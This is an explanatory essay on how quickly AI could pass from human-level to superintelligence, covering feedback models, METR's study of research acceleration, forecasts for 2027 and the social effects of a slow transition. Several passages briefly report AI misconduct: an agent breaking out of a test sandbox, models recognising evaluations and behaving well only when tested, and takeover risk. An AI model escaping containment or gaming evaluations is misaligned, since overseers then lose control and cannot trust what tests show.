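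Neither outcome has to last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the strength of the feedback can change, so progress might speed up for a while and then slow.

### How researchers estimate r

The basic way to estimate r is to compare how fast some kind of software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while total effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. Economists usually make this estimate with a model by Charles Jones, in which new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

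The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests. The developers also estimate how much stronger each improvement makes the program, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

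If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 21 years at an r of 0.83, 65 years at 0.68 (one standard error lower), and 11 years at 0.98 (one standard error higher). So even the best-measured value of r leaves the length of the passage very uncertain.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | tests and improvements recorded over time |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | number of authors, average gain in training efficiency |
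| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 | number of authors, average fall in the data needed |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | number of authors, average gain in efficiency |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | number of authors, average gain in efficiency |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | gains of 28% a year, programming workforce up 7% a year |
| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | research effort and productivity |

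Most of the estimates for software are above 1, but there is little evidence behind them. In each of the four fields between Stockfish and algorithms in general, Epoch AI had only one figure for average progress, so it could not check how well the model fitted and gives more weight to the Stockfish chess result. The figures for vision and reinforcement learning also measure how efficiently an AI can be trained, whereas the feedback model needs a measure of how efficiently it can be run. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about the estimate for algorithms in general.

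Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. Combining better training methods with the separate gains from prompting and tools could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. This gives them a range of about 1 to 4. But all the past progress came while researchers' computing power was growing, so for a world with a fixed number of chips they lower the range to 0.5 to 2.

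If the first doubling takes a year, that range runs from three years to a thousand. It is evidence that a fast passage is plausible, but it does little to exclude a slow one. In the discussion of another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses from five AI lab employees, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

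### If research needs more chips

The adjustment for fixed hardware may be far too small. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) first estimated r for language models by counting published papers, which gave a central value above 1. But paper counts are a poor measure of effort, because ideas cross between fields. For example, the residual connections used in language models owe much to work on computer vision.

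Their other estimate uses data on OpenAI since late 2022. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model training about 3-fold. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and staff for one-third. With those weights, total input grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is just under 1.

That figure describes research in which both inputs grow. When AI takes over and the chips stay fixed, only the labour grows. If ε is the share of the research input that comes from computing, the number that matters for the feedback becomes

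(1 − ε) × r.

With ε at two-thirds, this cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value. Ho and Whitfill find that all of their estimates then fall below 1. OpenAI's figures give an r of about 0.32, which means each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. Software feedback would stall almost immediately, and further progress would depend on getting more chips.

Their formula still allows extra labour to make up for missing chips to some extent. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu consider the case in which labour can't make up for missing chips at all, because each needs the other. The feedback then fizzles however quickly the number of automated researchers grows. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also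 take the most computing power to find and check, which is another reason for doubt.

Eth and Davidson have several answers. As software improves, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them each year. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. And automated researchers could concentrate on prompting and tools, which need fewer chips. These answers work only if experiments that use little computing power lead to the improvements that matter, and Josephson's result calls that into question.

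Ho and Whitfill think that experiments could help settle the dispute. One experiment would give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each group discovers. If groups with small budgets found nearly as much as groups with large ones, a shortage of chips would slow research only slightly.

The number of chips won't stay fixed, either. Companies keep buying more, and AI may help design better ones. Feedback too weak to speed itself up can still add to the progress from new chips. An r below 1 is therefore evidence against an explosion from software alone, but it doesn't imply that the passage will take thirty years.

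### What the model leaves out

The feedback model treats smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change little. They don't know how to convert intelligence into numbers of researchers, or whether doing so would raise or lower r.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) replaces the single number with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Greater efficiency doesn't help with tasks the AI can't do, and those tasks limit the speed of the whole project. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at optimising AI while improving far less at other valuable work. Takeoff could then be fast in AI research while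 the rest of the passage to superintelligence stayed slow.

The model also implies that, when r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, they would all be over in a little more than nine years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He also shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity. In models like this one, the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of the current capability, A, and for any power above 1, capability becomes infinite on some date. But if the rate is proportional to A × log(A), capability eventually outgrows every exponential and still never becomes infinite.

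The generation time is how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop, for instance to design and train a new AI that can design the next one. Ord's more practical point is that if this time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are.

A minimum training time can make a short passage much longer. Suppose each generation takes at least three months and at most doubles capability. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings take 4.1 years instead of 3.3. If the first doubling would otherwise take one month, every generation takes the minimum three months, and ten doublings take two and a half years instead of three months. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt a passage of a few months, but a weak reason to doubt one of a few years.

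Eth and Davidson expect the minimum training time to fall. If software makes training 30 times as efficient, developers can train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. They would have a strong reason to shorten training, since a system that took months to train might be out of date before it was finished.

### Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model

Davidson built a fuller model for Open Philanthropy in 2023. The passage it models starts when AI could readily do 20% of mental tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could do all of them. Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to get from the first point to the second. He then simulated how fast developers would close that gap as they spent more, chips and algorithms improved, and AI took over a growing share of the research.

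Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 10% chance that the passage from 20% to 100% would take less than three months, 25% that it would take less than a year and 80% that it would take less than ten years.

The length depends on the starting point here too. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so by the time it could do 20% of all mental tasks, AI would already be speeding up AI research a lot. The passage took longer if he measured it from the point when AI could do 20% of AI research.

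The weakest part of the model is the gap in effective compute, because nobody has trained an AI that can do every mental task and found out how much compute it needs. If the gap is much larger than Davidson assumed, the passage will take longer. Some abilities, such as judging research whose results take years to arrive, may also not come from more effective compute. His three years end when AI could do all the tasks, and don't include the time that firms, hospitals and courts need to start using it.

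The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model covers what happens inside an AI company in more detail. Its main milestones are an AI that can do all of the company's coding, one that can do all of its AI research, one that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence. The inputs include computing power, human labour, the trend in METR's time horizons and a measure of "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

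In the early stage, better AI produces code faster, which lets researchers run more experiments. Chips limit how much this speeds up research, even when coding is fully automated. After that, most of the feedback comes from research taste. An AI with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments and uses what it learns to build a successor with even better taste. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last, much as in the simple model with r above 1. If not, progress from software slows.

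The project runs the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, which produces a spread of possible lengths for the passage. In some runs superintelligence follows the automation of coding within about a year, while in others it takes far longer.

The extra detail means modellers have to guess more numbers. Changing a single parameter can move the forecast date for the automation of coding by decades, and the later stages rest on even less data. Research taste is the hardest input to estimate, because AI is behind people in some tests of it, such as choosing between research proposals, and ahead in others, such as choosing experiments. A modeller could reasonably expect a long passage or a short one, depending on which tests they relied on.

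## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Forecasters on both sides accept that AI now speeds up AI research, but they disagree about how much. One reading of the evidence from Anthropic is that AI has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast as before. Several forecasters who accept that figure expect AI to outdo the best human researchers in 2027. A sceptic who looked at the same company thinks AI itself may have sped up progress by a factor of not much more than 1.1, which would mean the feedback loop is still weak.

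### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used for training.

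The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models, and not the unreleased ones, could argue for a single jump at the model called Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

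The result also depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the result for Anthropic alone may be higher than this last figure because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

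That restriction to well-specified tasks matters. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life" which suggested that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding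 Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it.

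Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company already has. She adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

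### Tasks of 27 hours

Two weeks later METR released new measurements of what public models can do. Its older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, as METR warned from May 2026 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore added harder tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended.

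On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. In March 2025, the horizon was about one hour. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement, although they are improving there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is METR's daily work, so its staff are good judges of the result, but they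 may also have high standards.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who finished it, often with only a few attempts to draw on. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler carried that uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a published 27 hours might be 12 hours or 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

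A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. If horizons doubled at the same rate in both ranges, the models' underlying ability must have improved faster in the second.

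None of this shows what caused the improvement. A model that can do 27 hours of programming could help AI researchers a great deal, but horizons would also have grown if people had done all the research themselves with more chips. METR also based its task lengths on people who were new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

### Forecasts for 2027

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly moved. Less than three months later, the group announced a large change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even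 if they were the best in the world, than give up the AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks will arrive before 2028.

METR's study at Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence. They compared several ways of estimating a date from it and from related data.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
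| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software feedback is strong enough | some time in 2027 |
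| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the six forecasts rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. An error in the 1.7 figure would affect several of them at once.

The last row has a further problem. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. To produce the new date, the team kept only the runs with that speed-up. This is reasonable if the world has turned out to be one of the model's unlikely cases, but such an unlikely result may also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues take this possibility seriously and list possible mistakes without settling on one. When they also required the runs to match a more modest speed-up of 1.2 times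 in May, the predicted dates became later.

If these forecasts are right, the passage would be short. A superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, and an AI that outdoes experts in every other mental field would follow less than a year later, before 2028.

Paul Christiano, who in 2018 defended a gradual takeoff that might last a few years, now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this from his interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in which he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

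The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's staff had not expected a large effect either. Such surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast, though Mowshowitz thinks people should have revised theirs months earlier, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model.

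### More computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Karthik Tadepalli, who first endorsed METR's study and then had second thoughts, noticed that it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he cites a model by Greenblatt in which experimental compute at twice its usual trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. He also thinks Anthropic must have increased its experimental compute, because more productive researchers can each use more experiments and a sensible company would give them more chips.

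Tadepalli next questions the evidence that AI has made researchers much faster. In informal polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff were reporting by October 2026 that the latest model made their work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but outside analysts, including Tadepalli himself, used them to show that AI alone could explain the acceleration, which required only a sevenfold speed-up. He then calculated that if the speed-up really were sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models.

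The 98% comes from a rule that doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the staff, because people have to wait for one another and duplicate work. If it takes n² times as many people to match a team that is n times as fast, a sevenfold speedup is worth 49 times the staff. The company could then keep one researcher in 49, or about 2%, and do as well as before.

OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. By the same rule, the newest AI is worth a factor of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3. Tadepalli estimates that such a gain would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expects the true effect to be slightly higher.

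Other surveys support his doubts about self-reports. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had in mind earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

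Still, Tadepalli's figures don't fully explain what happened at Anthropic. Multiplying 1.24 for extra experiments by 1.11 for faster researchers gives about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. To reach 1.9 with the same boost from experiments, AI would have to contribute a factor of about 1.5. OpenAI's staff may also be a poor guide to Anthropic, whose internal models they have never used.

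Even if more experimental compute explains much of the acceleration, AI may have been the reason for buying that compute. Whether the cause is AI or spending matters mainly for predicting if the acceleration will last. Better AI can help build still better AI, while a company that has doubled its spending on experiments can't keep increasing it faster than the trend for long.

Tadepalli's other main argument is more about how long the passage will take than when it will start. He points out that METR's study, which is about AI automating AI research, provides no evidence about the step from there to AI that surpasses experts at everything. People who expect a long passage usually think that step is the hard one, because AI would need data from fields where nobody can collect it quickly. They could accept all of METR's numbers without changing their dates for superintelligence. This is a fair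 objection to any forecast that treats the two steps as one, although a superhuman AI researcher might find ways to learn from much less data.

Tadepalli's last argument is that if better internal models were now the main source of progress, the companies that had them should be pulling away. Google DeepMind's public models had been far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic six months earlier, but by November they had closed most of the gap. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

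### Twelve minutes at 80%

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well their agents do the companies' own work, and the results are much weaker than the benchmark scores. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs, with 79% success, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks needed to run models efficiently.

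Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these data discredit the best-known forecasts. His essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published on 21 November, compares agents' horizons, meaning the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time, on real work and on benchmarks. He extrapolated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure for real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

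The factor of 133 exaggerates the gap. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation at 80% success for the most advanced models, and its closeness to METR's 27 hours is a coincidence, because METR's figure is for 50% success. When Naam compares each company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models, the factor falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the hours are measured, since METR uses the time a newcomer would need, and a company's own engineers work faster on code they know.

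A gap of 33 times is still very large, and OpenAI's numbers hint at its cause. If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe the same sort of work, the agents' 50% horizon is a little over two hours, about eleven times their 80% horizon. Their success rate therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, and they fail many short tasks too. Something other than length must make those short tasks hard, such as unclear instructions, knowledge that colleagues never wrote down, or a request no one could fulfil. Naam discusses impossible requests among the objections to his essay, along with the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead of the others.

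The low 80% figure may matter less for AI's effect on research than it seems. A researcher who can quickly check an agent's work gains a lot even if the agent succeeds only half the time on a three-hour task. An agent working unchecked needs to be far more reliable. So the same data are consistent with AI being a very useful assistant now and full automation of research being some way off. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set its priorities and decided which results to pursue.

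### What to look for by the end of 2028

Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well after Kokotajlo's dates but early for someone who has argued that AGI was several decades away. Because their forecasts differ so much, the two should also expect different developments soon.

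| What to watch | Favours a passage of a few years | Favours a much longer one |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | climbs to three or four times the old rate | stays near twice the old rate or falls back |
| Computing power for experiments | stayed on trend while progress sped up | grew far above trend |
| Length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time | a working day or more | an hour or less |
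| Evaluations of AI that AI designs | METR's staff use them | METR's staff still reject nearly all |
| Expert work outside AI research | AI masters it within about a year of automating AI research | AI is still behind years after automating AI research |

The first row is the most direct test of the feedback, since AI that speeds up its own improvement should make the acceleration grow. A one-time gain from better tools or more experiments would leave progress faster but no longer accelerating. The test may become hard to interpret, because Anthropic's models are already close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks in the index. The test in the second row depends on companies publishing figures they now keep secret.

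METR's time horizon is not in the table because a continued trend would not settle much. Doubling every 3.6 months would take it from 27 hours to about 270 by November 2027 and about 2,700 a year later, which is more than a year of full-time work. Naam could accept this and still say that benchmark results don't carry over to real jobs. He would be right if the horizon reached 2,700 hours while the real tasks AI could do were still less than an hour long. If those tasks instead lengthened at the same pace as the horizon, they would reach about 20 hours by late 2028.

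If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed. If the evidence at some earlier point is four times as likely in a world headed for an explosion before 2029 as in one that isn't, Erdil's estimate of the chance of such an explosion should rise from 20% to 50%, and an estimate of 50% should rise to 80%. If the evidence is four times as likely in the slower world, those estimates should instead fall to about 6% and 20%.

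## What would a thirty-year transition mean for the people living through it?

Suppose the transition begins in 2030, when AI is roughly as capable as people across most mental work, and ends in 2060 with superintelligence and a society rebuilt around it. An American who takes a first job at 22 in 2030 is 52 in 2060, seven and a half presidential terms later. For most of that person's career, the newest AI systems have been better than people at some things and worse at others.

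That worker could not name the day when machines passed people, any more than Ord's hikers could say when they entered the cloud. The definition of intelligence would also change over thirty years, because when a machine passes a test, people often decide that the test measured less than they had thought. If a law promised every citizen an income "once machines surpass human intelligence", the courts might argue about the date for a decade. A law tied to the unemployment rate would be easier to apply.

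Parents would have to make choices about a world they can't picture. A child born in 2030 would look for a first job in about 2052, when the transition would be nearly three-quarters over. One reader of Ord's essay for Forethought surely went too far in commenting that transformative AI has already arrived in this sense, because no parent of a newborn knows how to guide the child towards a successful adulthood.

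### More time to correct mistakes

The main safety argument for a long transition is that weaker systems make their mistakes first, when the mistakes do less damage. Constantin (2026) reports something like this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for tests. There would have been no such warning if AI had gone from harmless to uncontrollable in a week.

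This helps only if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, and if the tests keep working. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as predicting that the main methods of checking a model's intentions will degrade further, and that models will more often notice when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test gives false reassurance, and twenty more years of such tests would add little.

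The argument is stronger for laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. If the transition took thirty years, Congress could work at its current pace and have fifteen two-year terms in which to pass a law, see how it worked and amend it.

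Workers would gain from the extra time too. If the workers in an occupation were spread evenly from ages 20 to 65, 1 in 45 would retire each year.

| Length of transition | US presidential terms | Terms of Congress | Original workers who retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.75 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 5 | 22% |
| 30 years | 7.5 | 15 | 67% |

An occupation that stops hiring can shrink by two-thirds in thirty years through retirements alone. Real change would be less even. If jobs disappear in step with an S-shaped adoption curve that rises from 10% to 90% over thirty years, retirements keep pace for about ten years and then fall behind. By year 25, about 16 of every 100 original workers would have had to leave before retirement. In a five-year transition, 69 of every 100 would have had to do so by the end.

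This smooth decline would hurt young people, since nobody would hire them into the occupation. They can train for something else more cheaply at 20 than their parents can at 50, and schools would have time to change what they teach. But training for something else helps only while other occupations are hiring. If AI takes over most kinds of mental work during the same thirty years, a generation could find many occupations closed to them at once, even though hardly anyone had lost a job.

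### Gradual disempowerment

A slow transition can also end badly without any sudden disaster. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the main systems of society, to the point of an existential catastrophe. They think this could follow from present trends and incentives, even without a hostile AI or a single great breakthrough.

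Institutions now serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff and customers. People can strike, refuse orders, leave or stop buying, so those in charge have to consider what they want to some extent. If machines can do the work more cheaply, this dependence weakens a little each time a machine replaces a person.

During a thirty-year transition, a country's firms might replace office staff because their competitors have done so. Wages would then make up less of national income, and the government would come to rely on taxes from a few companies that own AI. It would then have less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Once AI also did the work of police officers and civil servants, officials who objected to an order could no longer stop it by refusing to carry it out. Elections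 might still take place, but voters would get most of their information from AI systems that somebody else had paid for. Nobody would have to plan any of this, and each step would make the next one easier.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some of their governments have given citizens little say because they need little from taxpayers. Norway also has a great deal of oil money, but it had strong democratic institutions before the oil came and has remained a democracy. If the comparison holds, the laws and institutions in place early in the transition would matter a great deal.

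A long transition could make the problem worse because people get used to each stage. By year 25, most people in senior jobs would have spent their whole careers working with AI, and few would remember how to run a hospital or a tax office without it. Taking control back would require relearning those skills as well as winning a vote. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a loss of understanding more than any particular disaster. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying that in five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because finance, politics and science will have become too complicated for them.

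*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path in which AI displaces workers, who then can't afford basic necessities. Many systems and organisations cause this harm together, so safety engineers cannot fix it by repairing one faulty model. The study therefore concludes that much of the protection has to come after development, through managing how society takes up AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Paying everyone an income would block this path, but it would not restore people's bargaining power, because whoever pays the income could also cut it.

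*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. People who are losing income and status still have votes for much of that time, and they may use them to interrupt the progress. Public opinion gives this objection some support. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. But blocking a data centre is much easier than rebuilding an economy around people, so the objection is strongest for the early years.

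Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that institutions will stop depending on people. In a note on Anthropic's figures for the automation of research, he predicts that people will hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and will keep the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people enough points of contact to stay in control. He makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people, and he would rather regulate that than limit computing power.

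His prediction fits what has happened in software, where many companies still need programmers even though AI writes nearly all their code. It is much less certain that people will keep doing the work in between for thirty years. Deciding what to build next is hard to specify today, but writing a good history essay was also hard to specify until a few years ago.

### Thirty years of rivalry

In a longer transition, governments and companies would also spend more years competing over a technology that might give one of them a decisive advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier* blames commercial competition for a "race to the bottom" (Amodei, 2026), and governments have the same temptation to cut corners on safety.

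The length matters because small yearly risks add up. If rivalry brings a 1% chance each year of a disaster, such as a war over chip factories or the hurried release of an unsafe system, the total risk over thirty years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. A three-year race with a 10% chance each year carries about the same total risk, 27%. So a long transition is safer only if the yearly risk falls by a larger factor than the number of years grows. The yearly risk might well fall that much, since rivals who expect thirty years have less reason to panic and more time to negotiate, but nobody has measured it in either case.

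American strategists are already planning for a rivalry of unknown length. In a paper summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND advises the United States to keep its options open through a "Freedom of Action" strategy, because so much about the next phase is unknown. The strategy includes safety research, emergency plans and technology for checking whether other countries keep to an agreement. It also aims to secure a geopolitical advantage for the United States. If China followed the same advice, each country would spend the transition preserving its ability to get ahead of the other, and the tools for verifying agreements would be the most hopeful part of both plans.

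### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, suggests that people in AI may be framing the debate about its dangers in the wrong way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether the industry should slow down to prevent an explosion.

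The answer to his question depends on the danger. Speed matters a great deal for loss of control over a system that improves faster than people can test it. It also matters for mass dismissals, as the arithmetic of retirement shows. Other dangers depend mainly on what AI can do. An AI that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous whether it arrived after a week of self-improvement or ten years of ordinary research. The ten years would give people longer to prepare defences, but that would help only if they used the time.

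In the autumn of 2026, for example, AI systems found critical vulnerabilities in core parts of the internet's infrastructure, in what some called "Black October". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort to repair the software before attackers could use the flaws. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, expects another dangerous ability to follow soon, and then another, each with its own urgent project. He expects the projects to overlap and governments to make much of their AI policy amid the clamour.

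The possibility of gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, weakens the case that a long transition is safe. Even thirty years may leave little time for reflection, because they could consist of a series of emergencies that each leave officials too busy to think about where the whole process is going. It also weakens the case for stopping an intelligence explosion whatever the sacrifice, since gradual disempowerment can happen without one. A policy that only prevented runaway self-improvement could leave this mechanism untouched.

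### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

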